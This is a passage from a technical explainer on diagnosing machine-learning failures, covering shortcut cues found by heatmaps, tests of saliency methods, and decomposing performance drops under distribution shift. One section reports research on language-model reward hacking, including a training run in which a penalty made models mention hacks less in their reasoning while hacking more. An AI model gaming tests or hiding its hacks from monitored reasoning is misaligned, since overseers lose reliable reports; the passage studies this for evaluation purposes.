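Suppose the letter points to the right diagnosis in 95% of cases ($\pi$), and the model is correct in 98% of those cases ($a$) and 30% of the others ($b$). Its accuracy is then 94.6%. At a hospital where the letter is unrelated to pneumonia, the letter points to the right diagnosis only half the time ($\pi'$), and the model's accuracy falls to 64%. The drop is $(\pi-\pi')(a-b)$, or 0.45 × 0.68, which is 30.6 percentage points.

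The gap between $a$ and $b$ is a property of the model, so it already exists during the evaluation. It hardly affects the score of 94.6% then, because the letter misleads in only 5% of the test cases. An evaluator who suspected the letter could check those cases separately and find the 30% accuracy before deployment, but the overall score alone wouldn't reveal it.

Splitting the later drop between covariate shift and outcome shift may not reveal the shortcut either. If pneumonia is equally visible in the lungs at both hospitals, the relationship between the whole image and the diagnosis hasn't changed. The drop is then correctly attributed to covariate shift, because images of healthy lungs with the letter were once rare and are now common. But this doesn't explain why the model fails on those images.

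### Two shortcuts found with heatmaps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse".

The team explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a kind of feature attribution. It starts from the model's score for "horse" and works backwards through the model. At each step it divides the score among the quantities that produced it, until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$. The shares add up to the output:

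$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner crediting the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed this because people rarely look through the whole collection.

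When the team then cut the tag out of the pictures, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score fell sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The team didn't track the model in real use, so they predicted its later failure but didn't measure it.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks on the kind of data that several published COVID-19 detectors had used. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on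 X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers checked other possible causes. Simpler models had just as large a gap. An outcome shift was also plausible, because the published X-rays probably showed disease more often, whereas the Spanish diagnoses came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

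Heatmaps of the networks' predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the body is which. The style of this marker differed between the sources. To test its importance, the team swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280.

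As a control, the team swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only four swaps raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the marker can have a large effect but not how often it determines a diagnosis.

Testing at another hospital exposed this problem, but it would not reveal a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals too. If men are positive more often than women at both hospitals, a model could use sex as a cue and keep its score. The team concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, but did not measure the exact share.

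### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

In both cases a person looked at a heatmap, recognised something irrelevant and confirmed its effect by experiment. This works only if the heatmap depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some widely used heatmaps hardly depend on it.

One test of an explanation method replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Each replacement destroys more of what the network has learned. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't reflect what the network learned. A second test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network on them. That network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

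The simplest heatmap, which shows the gradient for each pixel, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This method computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps did not change however many layers the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. People had trusted these heatmaps because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

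Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for instance, adds up the gradient along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird, because the multiplication carries the picture itself into the explanation. But the signs of the pixel values, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately.

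*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later gave reason to judge guided backpropagation less harshly, by showing that the result of the weight test depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. It passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

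The weight test is still used as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a new image classifier whose heatmaps changed greatly when its weights were random. But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless dots would also produce a completely different picture for a random network.

### Planting a fault to see whether anyone finds it

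A harder test is to build a model with a known fault and check whether explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird on a picture of the sky and every dog on a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network labeled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to use the background. All the attribution methods the team tested put weight on the background.

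The methods did worse at revealing wrong training labels. The team flipped 10% of the labels and compared the heatmaps of a mislabelled picture with those of the same picture when the training set was labelled correctly. The pairs' similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so someone looking at the heatmaps would probably not notice the wrong labels.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, the model's answers and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the second model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended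 it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mostly because they could see its answers were wrong.

That makes shortcuts hard to find. A model that uses one gives right answers as long as the cue holds, so testers lack their most reliable evidence.

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when nobody suspects the cue. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one category of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog pictures. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to that category. They counted the model as relying on the cue if it then assigned more than 85% of those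 pictures to the category. For normal models, the share had to stay below 10%.

The study compared feature attributions with two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as "striped". Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

Attributions and concept activation could detect the cue when it was visible and the researchers already knew what it was. They were less effective when the cue was a blur. When the researchers explained predictions only for pictures without the cue, none of the methods conclusively separated the faulty models from the normal ones. Attributions also gave false alarms, because they could highlight a tag that the model did not rely on.

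A trial with 200 people had similar results. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the unwarned group detect that a model relied on a shortcut. Only concept activation helped the warned group, and only for visible cues.

These results seem to conflict with the case of the horse tag, which a heatmap exposed without anyone suspecting it. The choice of pictures explains part of the difference. When a picture has no tag, the tag plays no part in that prediction, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap might look normal. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined pictures that had the tag. An evaluator looking for unknown shortcuts should therefore explain predictions for many cases from the training data, which must contain the cue, and not just for a few typical ones.

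Thousands of heatmaps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, a program that computes a heatmap for every picture in a category and groups similar ones. A person then inspects the groups. For the Fisher vector model, the groups showed four ways of recognising a horse: by the horse and rider, by the hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures.

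SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so software fills in the borders of the others, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. SpRAy still needs a heatmap method that responds to the cue and a person who recognises that a group is odd.

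### When explanation methods disagree

Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, and sometimes both are correct. Suppose a score adds 10 points of risk for each earlier hospital admission, up to a maximum of 30 points, and a patient has had six admissions. The gradient assigns the admissions no importance, because one more or one fewer would not change the score. Integrated gradients, measured from a patient with no admissions, assigns them all 30 points:

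$$(6-0)\times\frac{3\times 10 + 3\times 0}{6} = 30$$

The fraction is the average slope between zero and six admissions. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change, and integrated gradients the difference from a patient without admissions. If the starting point is instead a patient with one admission, integrated gradients gives 20 points. DeGrave and colleagues averaged over many X-rays without COVID-19 as starting points, to avoid depending on a single arbitrary one.

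Other disagreements between methods mean that at least one is wrong about the model, as when one method's heatmap changes after the model's weights are changed and another's doesn't. Researchers can't tell which method to believe just by comparing them, since several may share a flaw. They therefore rank the methods by testing them on models with planted shortcuts, but the ranking depends on how they measure success.

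Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 attribution methods on the background shortcut using two measures. The first compared each heatmap with an ideal that weights the whole background evenly. The second also took into account which parts of the background the method highlighted when no animal was present. One method, VarGrad, scored 0.075 on the first measure, the second-lowest result, and 0.98 on the second, the highest. It probably concentrated on a few parts of the background, which might still have been useful to a person looking for the shortcut.

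*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tried to choose an explanation method in advance by running a set of faithfulness tests on a model with a planted shortcut. A smoothed and squared variant of integrated gradients did better than the ordinary version, so it was the more promising choice for finding the shortcut. Such tests are useful before a team relies on a method, but the best method for one model and one kind of cue may not be the best for another.

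### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text as an explanation of the answer, and it seems easier to interpret than a heatmap. But it can be unfaithful, either by including false details or by leaving out something that determined the answer.

Here, the equivalent of a shortcut is often a reward hack, in which a model passes a task's checks without doing the intended task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. As with the horse tag, the model scores well but may lack the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants hacks in programming and command-line tasks and measures how often leading models use them. A program can detect whether a model has used a planted hack, so the measurement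 does not rely on the model's own account or on a reader's judgement.

A model's account of its hacks can become less faithful during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

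If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them. But how often it mentioned hacking had become a poor measure of how often it hacked, because mentions fell while hacks rose.

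Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Both runs are from one company, and the analysed run was small, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

If a new version's reasoning mentions fewer hacks than the old version's, the new version may be hacking less, or its training may have made it less likely to mention them. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know how the developer trained both versions, or needs a measure of hacking that does not depend on the reasoning.

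### Changing the cue

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cue and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This test confirmed the horse tag and the X-ray markers as cues. The evaluator should write down the prediction before making the change. If a tag makes a model answer "horse", removing it from horse pictures should lower the score for "horse", and adding it to other pictures should raise it. Testing both matters because removing any part of a picture may lower a score.

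Adebayo and colleagues' check for planted shortcuts measures how much a model depends on a cue. An evaluator adds the cue to cases that lack it and that the model has not assigned to the suspected category, then counts how many the model moves into that category. If adding a marker changes the model's prediction to "COVID-19" for 90 of 100 X-rays, the model depends heavily on the marker. If it changes only two, a heatmap that highlights the marker is probably a false alarm.

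The same test works for language models. An evaluator can check whether a programming score rests on a hack by making the hack impossible and running the tasks again. If a model solves 80% of tasks when it can read the hidden tests and 50% when it can't, up to 30 points of its score came from reading them. The evaluator can check written reasoning by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model often switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning leaves out something that affected the result.

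However, an edited input may be unlike anything the model has seen. Cutting out a tag leaves a hole, and the hole itself may change the output. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that common classifiers give unreliable probabilities on the masked or blurred inputs that many explanation methods use. For example, predictions made with 90% confidence on such inputs might be right far less than 90% of the time.

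They also proved how this distorts explanations. Suppose a method judges a set of inputs $S$ by how much the model's loss falls when it can see them, compared with when everything is masked. For the loss that developers most often use to train classifiers, this fall equals

$$\text{baseline bias} + \text{information in the output about the label} - \text{calibration error}$$

The evaluator wants to know the middle term. The baseline bias is the error in the model's predictions when all inputs are masked, and the calibration error is the mismatch between its probabilities and the observed rates when it is given only $S$. A useful set of inputs can therefore look unimportant if the model is poorly calibrated on masked data. To correct this, Decker and colleagues' ReCalX adjusts the model's confidence separately for different amounts of masking, without changing which answer it ranks first.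 The resulting explanations were more stable and better at identifying the inputs that mattered for performance.

An evaluator can reduce the problem without new software by replacing a cue with a realistic alternative, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped one marker for another. They also used 1,000 random patches to measure how much an edit of that size changes the output by itself.

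A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret. The Fisher vector model could recognise a horse by its rider, hurdles or a tag, so removing the tag from a picture with hurdles might have little effect even though the model uses tags in other pictures. The evaluator should repeat the test on varied cases and remove suspected cues both separately and together. The result applies only to the model version tested, since retraining can add or remove a shortcut.

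## Dividing a performance change among shifts in the data

Changing a cue shows only what a model relies on. To find out what changed between the place where the model worked and the place where it failed, and how much each change reduced its performance, an analyst has to compare the data from the two places.

### A split into two parts

The coarsest way to divide a performance change is into covariate shift and outcome shift. To measure the outcome shift, the analyst compares the model's loss on source and target cases that have the same input. This is impossible for inputs that occur in only one of the datasets. For example, if the source data contain nobody over 25, the analyst can't tell from them how well the model would have done on a 60-year-old from the source population.

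Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on inputs that both datasets contain. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the frequencies of input $x$ in the source and target data. They define a shared population in which the frequency of $x$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

An input is common in the shared population only if it is common in both the source and target datasets. The analyst moves from source to target in three steps: first to the shared inputs, then to the target's link between inputs and outcomes, and then to the target's own inputs. The table shows these steps for the move from hospital A to hospital B, where the model made 20 more errors per 100 patients.

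| Patient mix | Link from record to outcome | Errors per 100 patients | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% routine, 20% complex) | A | 14 | |
| Shared (64% routine, 36% complex) | A | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| Shared | B | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| B (40% routine, 60% complex) | B | 34 | 9.6 |

The change in the mix adds 3.2 + 9.6 = 12.8 errors, and the change in the link adds 7.2. The Shapley values for these two changes were 12 and 8.

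With many input variables, counting how often each combination of values occurs is impractical. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether an input came from the source or the target data. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, and $\pi(x)$ is the classifier's estimated probability that input $x$ came from the target, a source case with that input gets weight $\pi(x)$ and a target case gets $1-\pi(x)$. Cases that look typical of only one dataset therefore get little weight. The weights never exceed 1, so an unusual case can't get a very large one.

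Cai and colleagues applied this to the model that predicts whether someone has a job, which was less accurate in Maryland than in West Virginia. The outcome shift accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the 8.4-point drop in accuracy, with a standard error of about 1 point. The team had created this shift by withholding each person's education from the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so two people with the same recorded data had different chances of having a job in the two states. An analyst who didn't know that education was missing might conclude that Maryland needed its own training data. When the team added education and retrained the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

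The size of each part also depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from satellite images. Both were trained on images taken before 2013 and did worse on images from 2016 onwards. One was an ordinary network, while the other, DANN, was also trained to make its internal features look alike for old and new images, which should have protected it against covariate shift. They used each network's internal features as the inputs when dividing up its drop in performance.

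| Network | Drop in accuracy (points) | From covariate shift | From outcome shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| DANN | 7.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

DANN had removed most of the difference between old and new features, but the same features now corresponded to different land uses in the old and new images. It was no more accurate on new images than the ordinary network. Both networks used the same images and labels, so whether a drop in accuracy counts as covariate or outcome shift depends partly on the features used to describe the images, not only on what changed in the world.

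### Switching one factor at a time

A two-part split can't tell a change in patients' ages from a change in their blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues divide the data more finely, starting from a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Suppose that age affects a patient's vital signs, and that both affect the risk of death. The frequency of each kind of case is then a product of three factors:

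$$p(\text{age})\; p(\text{vitals}\mid\text{age})\; p(\text{death}\mid\text{age, vitals})$$

If a hospital starts to receive older patients, the vital signs it records will change too, because vital signs vary with age. But if the relationship between age and vital signs stays the same and nothing else shifts, only age gets a share of the performance change.

Next, the analyst switches some factors to their target form and keeps the others in their source form. Three factors give eight combinations. The analyst has data for two, the source and the target, and has to estimate the model's loss for the other six.

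Zhang and colleagues do this by reweighting the source cases. Suppose hospital A took on hospital B's mix of patients and changed in no other way. Routine patients would be half as common, so each of A's routine patients gets a weight of 0.5. Complex patients would be three times as common, so each gets a weight of 3. The model made 8 errors on A's routine patients and 6 on its complex ones, and these now count as 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 3 = 22 errors. This is the number of errors to expect if only the mix had changed, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing any outcomes from B.

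With more variables, classifiers again replace counting. For each factor, Zhang and colleagues train one classifier that sees a variable and its direct causes, and another that sees only the causes. The weight is a ratio of odds:

$$w = \frac{\text{odds that the case is from the target, given the variable and its causes}}{\text{odds that the case is from the target, given its causes alone}}$$

If the odds that a 70-year-old with low blood pressure comes from the target are 2 to 1 given age alone and 6 to 1 given both age and blood pressure, the weight is 6 / 2 = 3, because low blood pressure at that age is three times as common in the target. When several factors switch together, the analyst multiplies their weights. The average loss of the reweighted cases estimates the loss for that combination, and the Shapley value uses the losses for all eight combinations to give each factor a share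 of the change.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial photographs of faces. They used a generating program to alter between one and six of nine factors, such as how often men are bald, and checked whether the altered factors got the largest shares. The method scored between 72% and 100%, depending on how many factors they altered. Some of its misses may not be mistakes, since an altered factor that doesn't affect the model's accuracy should get no share. But the team gave the method the correct causal graph, which few users will have.

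### Different orders answer different questions

A small example shows what the shares mean. A model predicts $y$ as $f(x) = x$, and its loss is the squared error. In the source data, $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $y$ equals $x$ plus random noise, so no model could predict $y$ better. In the target data, $x$ has mean 2, and $y$ equals $0.5x$ plus the same noise.

If $\mu$ is the mean of $x$ and $\theta$ is the slope of $y$ on $x$, the model's error on a case is $y - x = (\theta - 1)x$ plus noise. The average of $x^2$ is the variance plus the squared mean, or $1+\mu^2$. The average loss is therefore

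$$(\theta-1)^2(1+\mu^2) + \text{variance of the noise}$$

| Mean of $x$ | Slope | Loss above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The loss rises by 1.25 in total. Changing the inputs first adds nothing to the loss, and then changing the slope adds 1.25. Changing the slope first adds 0.25, and then changing the inputs adds 1. The Shapley value of each shift is its average contribution across the two orders, which is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.75 for the slope.

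Each of these numbers is correct. Switching the inputs first gives the effect of changing only the inputs, which is zero because the model was right for every value of $x$. Switching the slope first gives the loss the organisation would have avoided if the inputs had not changed. The Shapley value divides the total fairly when there is no reason to put either change first. It gives the inputs 0.5 because the wrong slope causes more loss at large values of $x$.

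The Shapley shares are a poor guide to repairs here. The inputs have a share of 0.5, but reweighting the source data to contain more large values of $x$ would recover nothing, because the slope in the source data is 1 everywhere. Changing the model to $f(x) = 0.5x$ would recover all 1.25. With only two factors, an analyst can avoid the problem by reporting all four rows of the table instead of any single split.

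With many factors, the full table is too long to report and slow to estimate. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, describe an alternative to Shapley values that switches each factor once, with causes before their effects. For ten factors, this requires nine intermediate estimates, while exact Shapley values require 1,022. The two methods give similar answers if each factor has about the same effect regardless of which others have been switched. Their answers differ greatly in the example above, where the effect of the inputs is either 0 or 1 depending on the slope.

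### Why the data alone can't settle the cause

Zhang and colleagues give an algebraic example in which the loss rises by the same amount whether $x$ causes $y$ or $y$ causes $x$. Putting numbers into it shows how a wrong causal graph misleads.

Let $y$ be the severity of a disease and $x$ a blood marker that the disease raises, so that $x$ equals $y$ plus noise. Severity and noise both have a variance of 1. The average severity is 0 in the source data and 2 in the target data, and the model predicts severity as $0.5x$. Its loss is higher by 1 on the target data. With the correct graph, the whole rise is attributed to the change in severity, because the disease raises the marker in the same way in both datasets.

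Now suppose an analyst draws the arrow from the marker to the disease. Among patients with marker level $x$, average severity is $0.5x$ in the source data and $0.5x + 1$ in the target data. The link from marker to disease appears to have changed, and the model's predictions are 1 too low at every marker level in the target data. The analyst therefore attributes the whole rise in error to an outcome shift.

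Both graphs fit the data perfectly, since the joint frequencies of two variables equal both $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$ and $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The correct graph gives a simpler account here, with one changed factor instead of two. An analyst could choose between the graphs on that basis, but only when sure that just one thing had changed.

### Patients in intensive care and slides of tissue

Zhang and colleagues' main case study is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on records from four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested it on records from four in the South. The Brier score was worse by 0.0366 in the South. Their method, which used a causal graph based on earlier research with the same database, attributed 0.0108 of that change, or 29.5%, to the difference in patients' ages.

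The team then looked at the patients' ages, found many more old patients in the South, and added data on older patients from the Midwest to the training set. The retrained model performed 10.8% better in the South, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on only the few Southern cases or on those cases merged with the original data.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers created the age shift themselves. Models often lose little performance between these regions, so the team made Midwestern patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to enter the training data. The study therefore shows that the method can find a known shift, but age's true share of the performance change is unknown. Adding older patients partly reversed the skewed sampling, so it was bound to help more than it might in a real case. The team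 also used only 250 cases from the South to imitate a hospital with little data, which is realistic but makes the figure of 29.5% uncertain. The digits of the two improvements, 10.8% and 36.6%, match those of the two Brier scores, 0.0108 and 0.0366, which may be a coincidence or an error in the paper.

Their other real-world case is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. For each hospital, the team trained a simple model to detect tumours and tested it on images from the other four. The method attributed most of the lost accuracy to covariate shift, meaning that the images looked different but the link between their appearance and the labels had not changed. This agrees with earlier findings that models for these images do better at a new hospital after learning from its unlabelled images, which would hardly help if that link had changed.

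### Working with less than a full graph

The intensive-care study could use an existing graph. An analyst without one might compare how often each value of each variable occurs in the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues show how this fails with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In the source data, colour matched the label 85% of the time, and an ordinary network learned to use colour as a shortcut. The team then changed how often the two matched. With the correct graph, the method attributed the network's whole drop in performance to the link between label and colour. For a second network, whose training had discouraged the use of colour, the method attributed almost nothing to this link. But when the team looked at each variable separately, colour got no share of either network's drop, because each colour was as common as before.

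Later methods require less causal knowledge. The method of Quintas-Martinez and colleagues needs only a causal order of the variables, such as age before vital signs before death, rather than a full causal graph. Many analysts could supply this order for a hospital's records, because some events obviously precede others.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, present a method that doesn't need a graph. The user only has to separate baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the other inputs. The method splits the performance change among shifts in the baseline variables, in the other inputs given the baseline, and in the outcome given all the inputs. A model that predicts hospital readmission was right for 70% of general patients but only 53% of patients with heart failure, and the method attributed the drop mainly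 to covariate shift. The accuracy of a model that predicts who has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, which the method attributed mainly to an outcome shift.

Assigning shares to single variables is harder without a graph, because the analyst has to guess how a change in one variable would affect the others. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, only the first of two variables changed directly, and this change affected the second. Three older methods attributed more of the performance change to the second variable. Feng and colleagues' method correctly attributed more to the first, because it checks how well each guessed shift reproduces the pattern of performance changes across groups of cases. The test was favourable to their method, though, because the simulated data contained exactly the kind of shift it considers. A later method by Singh and colleagues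 tests whether such guesses fit the data before reporting them.

A decision tree can also replace the graph when the analyst has no labels and only wants to explain a shift in predictions. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) treats each yes-or-no question in the tree as a factor and switches the share of cases where the answer is yes. For models that are not single trees, it adds an "unexplained" term for whatever the tree's questions don't capture.

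The method was tested on a random forest that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant by averaging the outputs of many decision trees. The forest's average prediction was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. Explanations based on single trees from the forest left between 0.4% and 31.2% of this shift unexplained, and the method keeps the best one. The groups in that tree may not correspond to causes, even if little of the shift is left unexplained.

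### Missing variables and faulty records

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the analyst has recorded every relevant variable. When one is missing, its effect is often counted as part of the outcome shift, as education's was in Maryland. A large outcome shift may therefore mean only that the recorded variables don't explain the change.

Economists face this problem in studies of unequal pay, where they have used similar decompositions since the 1970s. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues applied their method to American wage data from 2015, in which women earned $7.91 an hour less than men on average. Differences in education and occupation did not explain the gap, so the method attributed most of it to a difference between men and women in how wages depend on education and occupation. That part could reflect discrimination, years out of the workforce to care for children, or differences in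 bargaining, and the data were not enough to separate these causes. Similarly, a hospital that finds a large outcome shift still has to ask what its records leave out.

The recorded variables can also be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) considers a music-streaming service that uses listening activity to predict which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them cancel. If a software fault stops the service from matching customers to their listening records, recorded activity falls just as much, but customers listen and cancel as before.

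Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's new performance from old labelled data. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which in effect assumes that the recorded inputs have changed while each customer's outcome has stayed the same. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the customers who will cancel and wrongly flags fewer others.

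| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity only | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting works well if behaviour changed, but if the records are faulty, it does worse than assuming that performance stayed the same. The old data contain few customers with no recorded activity, and those few really had stopped listening. Reweighting uses them to represent the many customers whose records went missing, who are much less likely to cancel. When behaviour has changed and the records are also faulty, neither method does better than assuming no change.

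This experiment tested estimates made without new labels, but new labels would not remove the ambiguity. An analyst who had them would find a covariate shift, because more customers have no recorded activity, and an outcome shift, because a smaller share of those customers cancel. Neither shift would reflect a change in the customers themselves. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers log faults such as failed matches, reproduce them in the old labelled data and measure how much worse the model gets. Treating faults and population changes separately generally improved the estimates in their experiments.

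Labels can also vary with the person who makes them. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, extended Zhang and colleagues' method to models that outline multiple-sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's. In a second, they trained on three centres' scans and tested on the fourth's. They measured performance with the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap. The table shows how many percentage points of the change in this score the method attributed to each factor, with the spread of the results.

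| What the researchers varied | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| Imaging centre | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

On average, the factor that the researchers had varied received the larger share both times. But every spread is larger than its average, so the result for a single pair of annotators could easily be misleading. The other factor also received a share, which Gordaliza and colleagues suggest reflects real differences. For example, annotators may have worked on different sets of patients. It could also be an error in the method, and they call for tests on artificial data with known answers.

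### Inputs without a counterpart and unstable weights

Reweighting can give rare cases more weight, but it can't create cases that are missing from the source data. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that every case in the target also occurs in the source. Cai and colleagues' method requires only that the source and target share some inputs. It includes the effect of inputs that appear only in the target in its last step, the move from shared inputs to target inputs.

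They tested this with two employment models. One was trained only on people aged 25 or under. Its accuracy was 17.4 points lower on the general population than on people like those in its training data, and the last step accounted for 17.2 of those points. Training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. The other model's training data included all ages but too many young people. Its accuracy dropped by about 7.5 points, of which the first step, from source inputs to shared inputs, accounted for 2.0 and the last for 5.2. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise this model's accuracy from 69% to 80%.

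Cai and colleagues take a larger first step as a sign that reweighting may work. In the second model, though, the last step was still much larger than the first, so an analyst who went by the larger number would have paid for new data. The researchers call the boundary between the two steps somewhat arbitrary. The last step can also include an undetected outcome shift. If older people's chances of having a job differ between the two places for reasons other than age, an analyst can't detect this from data on the young, and the difference is counted as covariate shift.

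Even when the datasets overlap, the estimate may depend on very few cases. Suppose only 1 of hospital A's 100 patients were complex, compared with 95 of hospital B's 100. That patient would get a weight of 95, so the estimate for A with B's mix would depend almost entirely on whether the model was right about that patient.

Zhang and colleagues measured this instability in a simulation where they could calculate the correct shares. The outcome link's true share was 0.17. With 200 cases, the estimate's typical error was 0.18, larger than the share itself, so the estimate was practically useless. The typical error was about 0.12 with 10,000 cases and about 0.04 with 50,000. Estimates may be more accurate on other data, and the Brier score in the intensive-care study can't take extreme values, unlike the squared error in this simulation. Still, these figures are a reason not to rely on an exact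 share estimated from 250 target cases.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues reduce the problem by combining reweighting with regression, which predicts the loss from the inputs. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted loss at the source for input $x$, and $w(x)$ the weight. The loss to expect if only the inputs changed is

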